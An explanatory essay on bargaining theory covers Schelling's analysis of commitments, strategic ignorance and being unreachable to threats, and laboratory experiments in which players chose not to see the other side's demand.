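# Timing of commitments and information control in bargaining

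## Bargaining, binding commitments and the advantage of moving first

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, deals with how two parties divide a gain that neither can have unless both agree, as in house sales, wage talks, ransom demands and treaty negotiations. One strand of the theory concerns commitments. A party commits itself by removing or penalising its own later options, so that it will act as it has announced. It can then often leave the other party with a choice between a poor deal and no deal, so committing first is usually an advantage.

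A bargainer who learns of the other side's demand or threat before he can bind himself often does best to give in, and the other side knows this. He can therefore gain by being visibly out of reach until he can make a commitment that the other side will believe. Whether this works depends on a fairly simple mechanism, much of which the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* using the example of a house sale.

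### One house, many possible prices

In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both would prefer any price between those figures, known as the bargaining range, to no sale, but within that range a dollar more for one is a dollar less for the other. Schelling wrote that "there is no resting place" in the range. Neither party can hold a position just by insisting on it, because whatever price they are discussing, at least one of them would have settled for something worse, and the other knows it.

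The buyer could announce that he will pay at most $16,000, but the seller knows the house is worth $20,000 to him and has no reason to believe it. Schelling's remedy is for the buyer to make a legally enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

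The bet has to be big enough. With only $1,000 at stake, the buyer would still rather pay $18,000 and lose the bet than go without the house, and a seller who realizes this will hold out for more.

Schelling describes the buyer's incentives as "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly changed", and the tactic works only if the change is both conspicuous and irreversible. Irreversibility is hard to secure because the seller can track down the third person and offer him a small sum to cancel the bet, warning that if he refuses, she will sell at $16,000 and he will collect nothing. If he accepts, the whole price range is open to bargaining again. The buyer would do better to bet with someone the seller cannot find, or with so many people that buying them all out costs too much.

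The commitment must also be visible to the seller, because a buyer who binds himself in secret gives up flexibility and gains nothing in return. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014), a set of lecture notes on threats and deterrence, illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically poison the atmosphere after a nuclear attack but does not tell the Americans. The buyer needs his commitment to be credible, meaning that the seller believes it because the buyer now has no choice but to carry it out, or has made it in his own interest to do so.

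Even a visible, irreversible commitment does not help the buyer if the seller has committed first. Had she already bound herself to $19,000, his best reply would have been to pay it and still come out $1,000 ahead. Binding himself to $16,000 would only have ensured that no sale took place. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. If both parties know each other's limits, bargaining there ends as soon as one of them makes such an offer, and the other can only accept or refuse it. In a phrase Schelling borrows from accident law, the party who commits leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to avoid losing the deal.

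Actual commitments are less clear-cut than a bet. In Schelling's example, union officials want $2 an hour and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their own members that anyone who comes back with much less than $2 is incompetent. This makes it hard for the officials to accept less, and management can see that. But neither side can tell exactly how hard it is, and the officials may find that they have committed themselves to a figure management cannot pay.

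### The demand game, with and without sight of the other's demand

To analyze bargaining precisely, game theorists use a simpler model than a house sale, the Nash demand game, named after the mathematician John Nash. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) sets it up with 100 points. Player A demands a whole number of points from 0 to 100, and then player B does the same. If the two demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what he demanded. If they add up to more, both get nothing. We assume for now that each player wants only to earn as many points as he can, and knows that the other does too.

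Suppose first that B sees A's demand before making his own. If A demands 70, B can ask for 30 and get it, ask for less and get less, or ask for more and get nothing, so he asks for 30. If A demands 99, B asks for 1, since one point is better than none. A can foresee this, so he demands 99. He could demand 100, but B would then get nothing whatever he did, and A would have to rely on him to ask for zero rather than wreck the deal. A's demand works like the buyer's bet because A makes it first, B can see it, and A cannot take it back.

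Now suppose that B cannot see A's demand, and that both of them know this. A still enters his number first, but they might as well choose at the same time, because B cannot respond to a number he does not know. The usual tool for such situations is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices such that neither player could do better by changing only his own. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, including 50 and 50 or 80 and 20, because a player who asked for less would get fewer points, and one who asked for more would push the total over 100 and get nothing.

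People expect some of these pairs more than others, even though the arithmetic gives no reason to favour any of them. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, reports asking an informal sample of 40 people to divide $100 without communicating. Thirty-six of them asked for $50, and two of the others asked for $49 and $49.99. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that anything that draws both players' attention to one equilibrium can lead each to expect the other to play it, and playing it is then in their interest, even if they are selfish. An equal split is the obvious candidate here, and Poulsen predicts it.

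So B gets 1 point if he can see A's demand and about 50 if he cannot. Real people are less ruthless. Poulsen notes that in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing, proposers typically end up with 60 to 70 per cent of the money. They may care about fairness or fear that a low offer will be refused. If the same moderation held in the demand game, B would lose something like 10 to 20 points, rather than 49, by seeing A's demand, so he would still do better not to look.

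### Why more information can leave a bargainer worse off

This result goes against a sound rule about decisions that people make alone, which is that free information never lowers what the decision maker can expect to earn, provided he uses it sensibly. Suppose a farmer is choosing between wheat, which earns 10 in a dry year and 4 in a wet one, and rice, which earns 2 in a dry year and 12 in a wet one. The two kinds of year are equally likely, so without a forecast either crop earns 7 on average. With a perfect forecast, the farmer plants wheat for dry years and rice for wet ones, and averages 11. Even a useless forecast could not have made him worse off, since he could have ignored it.

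The argument works only if the weather is the same whether or not the farmer has seen the forecast. B's situation is different because A chooses what to demand based on whether B will learn of the demand. A demands 99 if B is going to look and 50 if he is not.

Unlike the farmer, B cannot look and then ignore what he saw unless he has a commitment to ignore it. If A were sure that B would demand 50 whatever appeared on the screen, A would ask for 50 himself, and looking would do B no harm. But once B sees a 99, he must choose between one point and none, and A knows he prefers one. Being unable to see the number serves as a substitute for that commitment. Game theorists call it strategic ignorance when someone chooses not to know something because of how others will behave when they know he is uninformed. Poulsen suspects that people's habit of treating information as a good thing, which serves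 them well in everyday decisions, works against them here, and he ran the game in a laboratory to see whether they could unlearn it.

### Chicken, or two commitments at once

The advantage of going first is an advantage for only one party. What happens when both try for it is easiest to see in the game of Chicken, named for a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses face. If neither swerves, they crash. Slantchev's notes contain a game between two states in a crisis that has the same structure, though he presents it simply as a crisis game. Each state can escalate or back down, with these payoffs (state 1's comes first in each pair):

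| | State 2 backs down | State 2 escalates |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 backs down | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| State 1 escalates | 1, −1 | −5, −5 |

Each state wants to escalate if the other will back down, and to back down if the other will escalate. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one side gets its way, and a third in which both choose at random, each escalating one time in five. In the third, both states escalate 4 per cent of the time, with disastrous results, and each state's average payoff is −0.2.

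If state 2 visibly destroys its own ability to back down before the game begins, as an army might by burning the bridge behind it, state 1 has to choose between −1 and −5, so it backs down. State 2 then gets 1 instead of an expected −0.2. A driver can do the same by ripping out the steering wheel in full view of the other driver. A reader commenting on *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, cautions that it helps to do this first, and that being the second driver to rip out the wheel "is a whole other matter".

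If both states burn their bridges without having seen the other do it, each ends up with −5. When neither can see what the other is doing, the decision whether to burn is itself a game of Chicken, with almost the same payoffs as the crisis it was supposed to settle. The only difference is that if neither state burns its bridge, they still have to play the crisis, which is worth −0.2 to each of them instead of 0. So even when both states have a means of commitment, they still face a game of Chicken, one step earlier.

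How often two such players clash depends on how much they lose in a clash relative to the prize. Myerson analyses a close relative of Chicken in which two people may each claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. When nothing marks out either of them as the rightful owner, each claims 99 times in 100 in the symmetric equilibrium. They clash about 98 per cent of the time, which leaves each with an expected gain of zero. With Slantchev's payoffs, where the loss from a clash is far larger than the gain from winning, the figure was 4 per cent. Impasses should therefore be more common when they do less harm, though a rare disaster may still be the larger worry.

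### Inbound and outbound channels

Schelling's "cross my heart" society also runs into this trouble when its members have to bargain by post. A letter binds its writer as soon as he signs it, but the other party doesn't know about it until it arrives. If both sign incompatible commitments before either letter arrives, there is no sale. Each writer therefore has to allow for the possibility that the other is already bound by a letter still in the post.

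A party's inbound channel is how it learns of the other side's demands, threats and commitments, and its outbound channel is how it makes its own position or commitment known. A bargainer may want one open and the other shut. In the house sale, proof of the buyer's bet has to reach the seller through the buyer's outbound channel, while a prior commitment by the seller to $19,000 would reach the buyer through his inbound one. In the demand game, B gains by shutting his inbound channel so that A's number cannot reach him. But A will ask for 50 only if he knows that B has shut it, so B needs a way to let him know.

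Being unable to send information has different effects. Schelling's example is the mandatory secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot sell his vote, and he is safe from threats because nobody can tell whether he complied. A house buyer who uses a bet to commit himself, however, needs to be able to prove that he made it. Schelling thought that being able to send messages but not receive them might be even better than having no communication at all, and his argument for being unreachable starts from this idea.

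A bargainer who cannot receive messages does not learn what the other side has done. Not knowing the other side's payoffs can occasionally help too. In another of Schelling's informal experiments, two players won prizes only if they picked the same letter from a list of five, and each letter was worth a different amount to each player. In one variant, one player knew only his own prizes and his partner knew both sets. Most pairs in this small sample settled on the letter that was best for the uninformed player, since his partner knew he had only his own prizes to go on.

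In a price negotiation, the same kind of ignorance is more often a hazard. A buyer who does not know that the seller will accept no less than $16,000 may commit himself first, openly and irrevocably, to paying no more than $15,000. Although his commitment meets every condition for being effective, he does not get the house because his maximum is below her minimum.

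## Schelling's bargainer who cannot be reached

Schelling argued in his 1956 essay that a bargainer may be better off not knowing what the other side has already committed itself to, even though not knowing the other side's limits can lose them the deal. He argued this first for ordinary haggling and then for threats. The argument about threats is more useful, but it is also easier to get wrong because it holds only if events happen in a particular order.

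### The oath and the letter

Two people in the same room can hardly both swear "cross my heart" to incompatible prices by mistake, because whoever speaks second has heard the first oath. People bargaining by letter can make this mistake. Schelling gives no figures for this case, but the $20,000 house can illustrate how likely a clash must be before it is better to hold back. Suppose the buyer is considering committing to $17,000 and the seller to $19,000. At $17,000 the buyer gains $3,000 and the seller, who would have taken $16,000, gains $1,000. At $19,000 the gains are reversed. Assume that if one party holds back, the other commits and gets the price he or she wants. Holding back is then worth $1,000, while committing is worth $3,000 if the other party does not commit and nothing if both do. Each should therefore commit unless the chance that the other has committed, or will commit before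 the letter arrives, is above two in three.

Next, suppose that the buyer is away, somewhere he can send letters but not receive them, and that the seller knows this. Her oath can no longer deter him from committing himself, because he will not read it in time. Signing it would only make a failed sale more likely, so she does better to wait for his letter and accept $17,000. The buyer has become, in Schelling's words, "the one who cannot be deterred from his own commitment". His absence helps him only if she knows about it, since otherwise she would sign as readily as before.

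A buyer who stays has the same protection if oaths take effect through a ceremony he does not know, because he can watch the seller perform it without realizing that she has sworn an oath. As long as she knows he would not recognize the ceremony, she understands that only her own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

Schelling adds a complication in a sentence that can be read in two ways. If a person who cannot communicate pretends not to know it, he writes, the other party may hold back too, for fear that the first will commit himself unwittingly. The pretender could be the seller, whose letters are not getting through. If she seems to think they are, the buyer has to worry that she will sign an oath, confident that he will read it and yield. She would then regain some of what she lost through his absence. The pretender could also be the buyer, in which case the seller fears that he will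 take her silence to mean she is not bound, and sign an oath himself. The sentence begins "On the other hand", which favours the first reading. If that is right, going out of reach does not guarantee an advantage, because the party left behind can act as though the channel still worked.

### Threats need a listener

A threat here is a promise to hurt both sides unless the victim complies. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, models this as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Punishing would hurt the threatener too, so the victim has reason to doubt that he would do it. Ellsberg lists four ways to overcome this doubt. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational. None of these helps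 the threatener if the victim never finds out about it.

Schelling illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*. Angelo holds a prisoner he means to kill and has no reason to torture. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother's life, Angelo proposes a dishonourable bargain. She declines, and he threatens to have her brother tortured unless she submits. The threat was worth making only because she had revealed her identity and come within earshot. She would have done better to stay away, or to disappear into the crowd before he could make the threat.

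A potential victim can exploit this by acting before the threat is made, and the 1956 essay describes several such defences. A traffic officer with numbered tickets that he cannot erase writes down the licence number before he speaks to the driver, so the driver has nothing left to threaten him about. At Yale, instructors could not change a course grade once it was on record, which protected them from angry students. Schelling also includes being unavailable for messages, or destroying the channel that would carry them.

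According to Schelling, making oneself unreachable can work even when the victim does it "in an obvious effort to avert threat". A bluff, such as pretending to be too stupid to understand a threat, is likely to fail once the threatener sees through it. But a man who has cut his telephone line cannot hear the threat, even if the threatener knows why he cut it.

Real incomprehension may be even better than a cut line. Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, recalls how British and American diplomats tried to explain to Mossadegh, the Iranian leader, what would happen to his country if he remained obstinate in the dispute over the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. Apparently they could not tell whether he understood them. Schelling argues that you will probably not bother to threaten someone who cannot hear or understand you. The diplomats did press Mossadegh, though, so this is a case of threats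 failing, and Schelling infers from it that people would refrain from making them.

### The vulnerable period

A victim who wants to avoid a threat by being unreachable has to be out of reach before the sender commits himself to it. Schelling says that being out of town "does no good" if the sender has already committed himself when the messenger arrives.

Suppose a factory buys a part from a single supplier, and the supplier is considering whether to threaten to stop deliveries for a month unless the factory pays more. A stoppage would hurt both firms. The factory's board meets on Friday, when it can adopt a price ceiling that nobody can lift until the next quarter. Before Friday, the purchasing manager is free to agree to any price.

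The factory is vulnerable in the days before the meeting, when a threat can reach it but it cannot yet bind itself to refuse. If the supplier publicly pledges on Wednesday to stop deliveries, and the manager hears of it, his best response is to pay. Suppose instead that the manager made himself unreachable on Monday and the supplier knows it. A pledge would then only oblige the supplier to stop deliveries and lose money, since nobody at the factory could respond by paying. So the supplier makes no pledge, and the board adopts its ceiling on Friday.

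Communication now helps the factory instead of hurting it. A supplier that has not heard about the ceiling may still make its pledge on Saturday, which would bind the two firms to incompatible positions. The manager should therefore announce the ceiling immediately. He can also start reading his post again, provided the ceiling is firm.

| Situation | Inbound channel | Outbound channel |
|---|---|---|
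| Neither firm is bound yet | Shut, so that a threat would have no effect | Open, so that the supplier knows the inbound channel is shut |
| The factory has bound itself first | Can reopen | Open, to announce the ceiling |
| The supplier has bound itself first | Open, since shutting it only loses the chance to comply | Open, to look for a way out |

Being able to bind itself sooner would not always make the factory safer. Schelling has an example in which the ability to make commitments is itself the problem. North and East have two matters to settle. On one, East wants a concession from North. On the other, their interests coincide, but East could spoil the result for both. If the shared matter comes up first and North cannot bind himself in advance, East's threat to spoil it is useless, because East has to act before North can make the concession. But if North can bind himself, East can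 demand that he commit to the concession at once. North is safe if he has already bound himself to refuse before East speaks. Otherwise, he is better off if he cannot make promises or if East cannot reach him.

All this depends on who knew what, and when. Myerson recounts that most game theorists of the 1950s used models that left such questions out. They reduced a game with many stages to a single simultaneous choice of plans, and often further to a list of what each group of players could secure by cooperating. Myerson credits Schelling's examples with showing John Harsanyi, Reinhard Selten and others why game theory needed better ways to represent information and timing.

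### How sure must the bargainer be that the other side notices?

Suppose two players are again dividing 100 points, and one of them can either look at the other's demand or shut his inbound channel. If he looks, he finds a demand for 80 and takes the remaining 20. If he shuts the channel, he asks for 50. If the other player notices that it is shut, she also asks for 50, and they split the points equally. Otherwise she still asks for 80, the demands add up to 130, and both get nothing.

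If *p* is the chance that the opponent notices, shutting the channel is worth 50*p* points on average, which is more than 20 when *p* is greater than 0.4. The channel may also carry information the bargainer would want. If he loses 5 points on average by missing it, shutting the channel is worth 50*p* − 5, which is more than 20 only when *p* is greater than 0.5.

These thresholds depend heavily on how the opponent treats someone who is listening. Against an opponent who would demand 99, listening is worth 1 point, so closing the channel is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent will notice is just over 0.02, leaving aside the missed information. An opponent as moderate as the typical proposer in an ultimatum game would leave the listener with 30 to 40 points. The chance then has to be above 0.6 to 0.8, or above 0.7 to 0.9 if the missed information is worth 5 points. Closing the channel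 is therefore mainly a defence against greedy opponents. With a reasonably fair one, the bargainer should usually keep listening unless he is very confident that the other will notice.

The opponent gets 80 if the bargainer listens, 50 if the channel is shut and he notices, and nothing if it is shut and he does not notice. Once the channel is shut, he is better off knowing, but beforehand he wants the bargainer to think that he would never notice. A bargainer who puts the chance that the opponent will notice at 0.3 expects only 15 points from shutting the channel, so he leaves it open and gets 20. This is the seller's trick of seeming to believe that her letters are getting through, seen from the other side.

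### Delegates with fixed instructions

Few people can disappear whenever someone might threaten them, but a bargainer can instead send a delegate who has no power to change his orders. In Schelling's example, a board of directors authorizes its agent to pay at most $16,000 for the house, and the directors cannot meet again for several months. The seller can talk to the agent for as long as she likes, but he cannot go above that price.

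A principal can get the same result with a messenger if the bargaining has a time limit. He sends the messenger with an offer and makes sure they are too far apart for new instructions to arrive in time. Cutting off communication then commits him to the offer, rather than only protecting him until he can commit, because only he could improve the offer and he cannot reach the messenger before the time limit.

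*Credibility*, a course outline based on a chapter of Avinash Dixit and Barry Nalebuff's *Thinking Strategically*, lists cutting off communication alongside burning bridges among its topics on credible commitments. In an example from Schelling, a husband and wife are arguing by telephone over where to meet for dinner, and the wife wins by saying where she is going and hanging up. She has made no binding promise, and he might have changed her mind if she had stayed on the line. Unlike the factory, whose ceiling cannot be lifted, a party with a weak commitment may therefore need to keep blocking incoming messages even after it announces its position.

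Instructions can also bar representatives from discussing one subject while leaving the rest open. In tariff talks on cheese and cars, one country might threaten to raise an unrelated tariff purely as a punishment. If the other country's representatives have no authority even to take notice of other goods, the first country has to save the threat for another occasion, while the talks on cheese and cars continue. The other country gives up much less this way than by staying away altogether. But a concession on one subject is sometimes the only way to compensate for a concession on another, and Schelling points out that some measures get unanimous support only when bundled.

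*The Art of Commitment* describes two military versions. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize if the country came under armed attack, with or without a government order. They were to assume that any order to stop issued in the government's name was false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb. A Swiss order of April 1940, distributed to every soldier, declared that Switzerland would fight and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda. An invader would have had little to gain from capturing either government and forcing it to call off the defence. Schelling thought both orders were probably meant for discipline and morale, with deterrence as a possible extra benefit. He also warned that such arrangements can be quite dangerous. One danger is that a government with a good reason to stop fighting would have trouble convincing its own army.

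Schelling observes that agents may earn more from reaching an agreement than from getting good terms, which would make them softer bargainers than the people they represent. Agents can also be threatened or bribed. He suggests that rotating policemen and watchmen, or assigning them in random pairs, guards against both, presumably because an outsider does not know in advance whom to approach.

### Missed warnings and messages that get through anyway

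A party that shuts out threats also shuts out warnings. In a warning, the sender says what it would in fact do, and both sides can gain if the message gets through. In 1950, as American forces advanced through North Korea towards the Yalu River, China tried to warn them that it would fight rather than let them occupy the whole country. The Americans did not receive the message, did not understand it or did not believe it. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that if they had received it correctly, the one thing they would not have done was extend their forces so vulnerably. Nobody had closed this channel on purpose, so the episode does not test the tactic, but it suggests that a party can lose far more than 5 points in 100 by missing a message.

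The bargainer cannot avoid this drawback by reading everything and then disregarding the threats. Schelling notes that no player can convincingly commit himself to forget something, so the bargainer has to decide whether to listen before he knows what he would hear.

The manager may also learn of a commitment indirectly. Schelling acknowledges that evidence of a commitment can travel by newspaper or hearsay, so a supplier could announce its pledge on the front page without contacting the manager. The factory would have to cut off everyone who might pass on the demand, along with everyone who might agree to it on the manager's behalf. For kidnappings, Schelling suggested confining the victim's friends and relatives, which he called "perhaps impractical". A partial leak may be less serious. A witness in protective custody can guess that something bad will happen if he gives the wrong testimony,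 but he cannot be sure what the people behind the threat want him to say. Schelling thinks this uncertainty is enough to prevent them from intimidating him into false testimony.

The worst outcome occurs when the threatener wrongly believes that his threat will get through. He commits himself, the threat does not arrive, and he has to carry it out, which hurts both sides. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to make it plain that no messages are reaching them. They should catch no one's eye, show no reaction to jeers, and behave as if they could not tell one rioter from another. He suggests that this kind of unresponsiveness may have given federal troops in Little Rock some immunity to intimidation, and notes that state troops quelled the Detroit race riot of 1943 after the local police had failed.

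These examples are suggestive at best. Troops from elsewhere also do not have to live among the rioters afterwards, so they have less to fear from a threat even when they understand it. Schelling mentions this too, and we cannot separate the two explanations in either case. He also concedes in the 1956 essay that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

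### When the other side stops listening too

Both sides can use the same tactic. Schelling describes a driver at a busy junction who avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic. If the driver has evidently seen the policeman's signal and ignored it, the policeman has to stop work and give him a ticket, but if the driver has not seen it, the policeman can put it down to stupidity. The policeman does not want to stop work either, so he benefits from not seeing a driver who openly disobeys. It does little harm here if both look away, and the same is true in the demand game if each player asks for 50.

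The danger comes when each side stops listening and then binds itself. Schelling considers striking railway workers in Japan who halted trains by sitting on the tracks. An engineer could respond by setting the throttle to a slow forward speed and conspicuously climbing down from the cab. He could not stop the train until it caught up with him on the other side of the station and he got back on, so the strikers would have to move. They could forestall him by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if they convinced him of this before he left the controls. If both sides committed themselves without looking, nobody could prevent the deaths.

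In the division of 100 points, suppose the opponent has a 0.6 chance of noticing. Ignoring missed information, shutting the channel is then worth 30 points, compared with 20 for listening. But if one time in three an opponent who notices has already bound himself to his demand for 80, shutting the channel is worth only 20, the same as listening.

Schelling expected this danger to be partly self-limiting, because people who realize that both sides may commit at once will be more reluctant to commit. How much this reluctance reduces the danger is a question for formal models of double commitment. He also thought that two parties who had bound themselves to a disastrous course would both want to undo it, though each would prefer a different way out. They would have to talk to find one, so a supplier that has pledged to stop deliveries and is having second thoughts needs to be able to reach someone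 at the factory.

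## Laboratory bargainers who choose not to see the other's demand

A laboratory experiment can measure how many people would think of closing a channel to avoid a demand and how much they would gain by it, which Schelling's examples cannot. In 2006, 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen played the 100-point demand game, and some of them could choose not to see the other player's demand. Poulsen reported the results in 2007. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, reanalysed the data with more careful statistics, and Poulsen and Roos (2010), in *Do people make strategic commitments?*, reached the same main conclusion in the journal version. People learn to refuse information that would hurt them, but it takes them a while.

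### Four versions of the game

A computer assigned each participant the role of player A or B for all 15 rounds and matched every A with a random B in each round. A always entered a demand before B did. After each round, the two players saw both demands, their own earnings and whether B had looked at A's demand. A hundred points were worth about $3.60, and the average participant received about $31.

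In the "observed" version (72 participants), B decided at the start of each round whether to see A's demand, and A learned of this decision before making the demand. The "hidden" version (44 participants) was the same except that A did not learn B's decision. In the "late" version (64 participants), A made the demand first and B then decided whether to look at it. The remaining 74 participants played a version in which B always saw the demand.

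In theory, B should refuse to see A's demand in the observed version but should look at it in the other two, where A does not know about a refusal and so cannot respond to it.

### Unlearning the habit of looking

At first, fewer than 40 per cent of the B players in the observed version refused to look, but by the last rounds more than 85 per cent refused. The average over all 15 rounds was 70.7 per cent, and Poulsen and Roos estimate that the share rose by about 3.5 percentage points a round. In the other versions, most B players sensibly chose to look from the start. B looked 81.8 per cent of the time in the hidden version and 88.8 per cent in the late one.

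So people needed practice to turn information down, but hardly any to accept it. This supports Poulsen's suspicion that people have to unlearn the habit of treating information as a good thing. In the 2009 analysis, a player was more likely to refuse if he had refused in the round before, and also if refusing had earned him a lot in the past. Poor earnings from looking had a weaker effect, which was not statistically significant. Players seem to have learned more from seeing a refusal succeed than from being exploited when they looked, so they had to try refusing at least once.

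The early rounds are therefore probably the better guide to how an inexperienced negotiator would behave, since someone who faces a ransom demand once in his life does not get 15 attempts with feedback after each. Learning may also be slower when the situation is more complicated. Poulsen and Roos compare their results with an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which two competing firms chose when to set their output. Each firm's best choice was to move in the first period whatever its rival did, but many participants waited, and the share who waited fell very slowly. One possible reason, which Poulsen and Roos mention, is that those participants also had to work out how output affected profits, whereas dividing 100 points is easy to understand.

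Some people refuse to look for reasons other than strategy. In an ultimatum game that Poulsen ran with Jonathan Tan, proposers could find out the smallest offer the responder would accept, and a selfish proposer could then have offered exactly that. About a third of proposers declined to find out and offered half. Refusing had no strategic use in the hidden and late versions of the Copenhagen game, so the refusals there give a rough idea of how often people refuse for such reasons or by mistake. B refused 18 per cent of the time in one and 11 per cent in the other, compared with 71 per cent when A could see the refusal.

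The small gap between 18 and 11 per cent may have arisen because B decided before A made the demand in the hidden version and felt that this gave him some influence over A, although he had no more than in the late version. The difference was statistically significant in the 2007 paper when all the rounds were pooled, but it had disappeared by about the ninth round. It was not significant in the 2009 analysis, which allowed for the fact that people in the same session influence each other.

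### What refusing to look earned

The table gives average demands and earnings in points over all 15 rounds.

| Version and B's decision | A's demand | B's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B always looks | 60.2 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 34.6 |
| Observed, B refuses | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Observed, B looks | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Hidden, B refuses | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
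| Hidden, B looks | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Late, B refuses | 59.5 | 48.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 |
| Late, B looks | 59.5 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 34.6 |

For the observed version, the text of the 2007 paper gives B's earnings after looking as 34.6 points, but the paper's table and the 2009 paper both give 31.2. The lower figure must be right, because both papers report that the two players together earned 77.1 points in these encounters, and A earned 45.9 of them, which leaves 31.2 for B.

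When A saw that B had refused to look, he asked for exactly 50 in 343 of 382 encounters. B asked for exactly 50 in 337 of them, and the two players reached agreement in 356, or 93 per cent. When B chose to look, they agreed in 120 of 158 encounters, or 76 per cent.

In most of those failures, B saw how much A had left for him and deliberately asked for more, so both got nothing. In the version where B always looked, 22 per cent of B players did this when A demanded 65, and 70 per cent when A demanded 80. A demand for 65 therefore earned A about 51 points on average, and a demand for 80 only 24. This explains why A typically asked for about 60 and not 99.

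B earned 15 points more when he visibly refused to look than when he visibly looked, but the difference may not be due to refusing alone, because B chose whether to look. Players looked mostly in the early rounds, when everyone was less experienced, and those who kept looking may have differed in other ways, such as being quicker to reject a poor offer.

A fairer comparison is between all players in the observed version, whatever they chose, and the players who had to look. B averaged 41.9 points in the observed version and 34.6 in the other, so having the option was worth about 7 points to him. A's average fell by only about 3 points, from 48.9 to 46.0. More than half of B's gain therefore came from deals that would otherwise have failed, and the rest came from A's share.

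Choosing to see A's demand may leave B slightly worse off than having to see it. A asked for 63.3 points on average when B had chosen to look, compared with 60.2 when B had to. Poulsen suggests that A took the choice as a sign that B would settle for little. But the later analysis does not find this difference significant, so it may be chance.

### How likely must it be that the refusal is noticed?

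In the hidden version, B earned only 21.4 points when he refused to look. He asked for about half, as he would have after a visible refusal, but A had no reason to ask for less than usual, and most of these deals failed. Others succeeded because some A players asked for 50 or less anyway.

These figures can be used to repeat the earlier calculation of when B gains by blocking incoming information. Let *p* be the chance that A learns B's decision about whether to look before making his demand. B then expects 46.3*p* + 21.4(1 − *p*) points if he refuses to look and 31.2*p* + 33.7(1 − *p*) if he looks, so refusing is better when *p* is above about 0.45. If refusing also loses him 5 points on average because he misses useful information, *p* has to be above 0.63.

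The estimate is rough because it rests on only about 60 refusals in the hidden version, and because the players chose whether to look there too. Using earnings from the late version instead lowers the threshold from 0.45 to 0.37. Still, both figures are close to the 0.4 calculated from invented numbers in the previous section, though this is partly luck. An unnoticed refusal did less damage in Copenhagen than in that example, but looking was also more profitable, and the two differences largely offset each other.

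The calculation also assumes that A does not change his demand when he cannot tell whether B has looked. He might instead lower it in case he is facing a B who refused to look. Given how B players actually behaved, Poulsen calculates that A would have earned the most by demanding 60 when B always looked, but only 50 in the late version. He attributes the difference to the B players, about 11 per cent, who refused to look and then usually asked for 50. The A players seem to have responded only a little. Their average demand in the late version was 59.5, although more of them asked for exactly half.

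### Demands that may or may not get through

A player in Copenhagen could avoid seeing the demand by refusing to look, but outside the laboratory a bargainer can often only reduce the chance that a message reaches him. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006), in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, studied this situation with 60 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin. Both sides knew the exact probability that the demand would arrive, but whether it would arrive was uncertain.

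The participants divided 100 units in each of 60 rounds. After the first player made a demand, the computer showed it to the second player with a probability of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. Both players knew the probability beforehand. If the second player saw the demand, he could only accept or reject what was left, as in the ultimatum game. Otherwise he made his own demand under the usual rules.

To predict what selfish players would do, Fischer and colleagues use risk dominance, a criterion that selects the equilibrium that is safest for players who are unsure of each other. In this game, it selects the division at which both players would lose the same amount, on average, if their demands clashed. If the first player demands *x*, the second player sees the demand with probability *w*. A selfish second player accepts any demand he sees, so the first player can lose *x* only if the demand goes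 unseen, and his expected loss is (1 − *w*)*x*. The second player stands to lose his share, 100 − *x*. These losses are equal when *x* = 100/(2 − *w*), which is 50 if the second player never sees the demand and 100 if he always does.

| Chance that the demand is seen | Predicted first demand | Actual first demand | Demand of an uninformed second player | Deals that failed when the demand was unseen | Demands rejected when seen |
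|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 50.3 | 49.5 | 25 of 369 | 0 of 39 |
| 0.3 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 49.0 | 19 of 354 | 1 of 112 |
| 0.7 | 76.9 | 55.7 | 47.8 | 51 of 134 | 38 of 336 |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 44.9 | 21 of 49 | 90 of 407 |

First players demanded more when the second player was more likely to see the demand, though far less than the formula predicts. They asked for half whether the probability was 0.1 or 0.3. Poulsen and Roos conjecture that a second player who could choose the probability would set it to zero. The Berlin data suggest that he could leave it at 0.3 and do about as well. His protection against high demands weakens somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, but the experiment did not test values in between.

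Both players are harmed when a message that usually arrives fails to, because the first player relies on it and the second cannot yield to a demand he has not seen. In the bottom rows of the table, the first player's demand had a 0.9 chance of being seen. The first player asked for more than half, and a second player who had not seen the demand gave way only slightly. They clashed in 21 of 49 cases.

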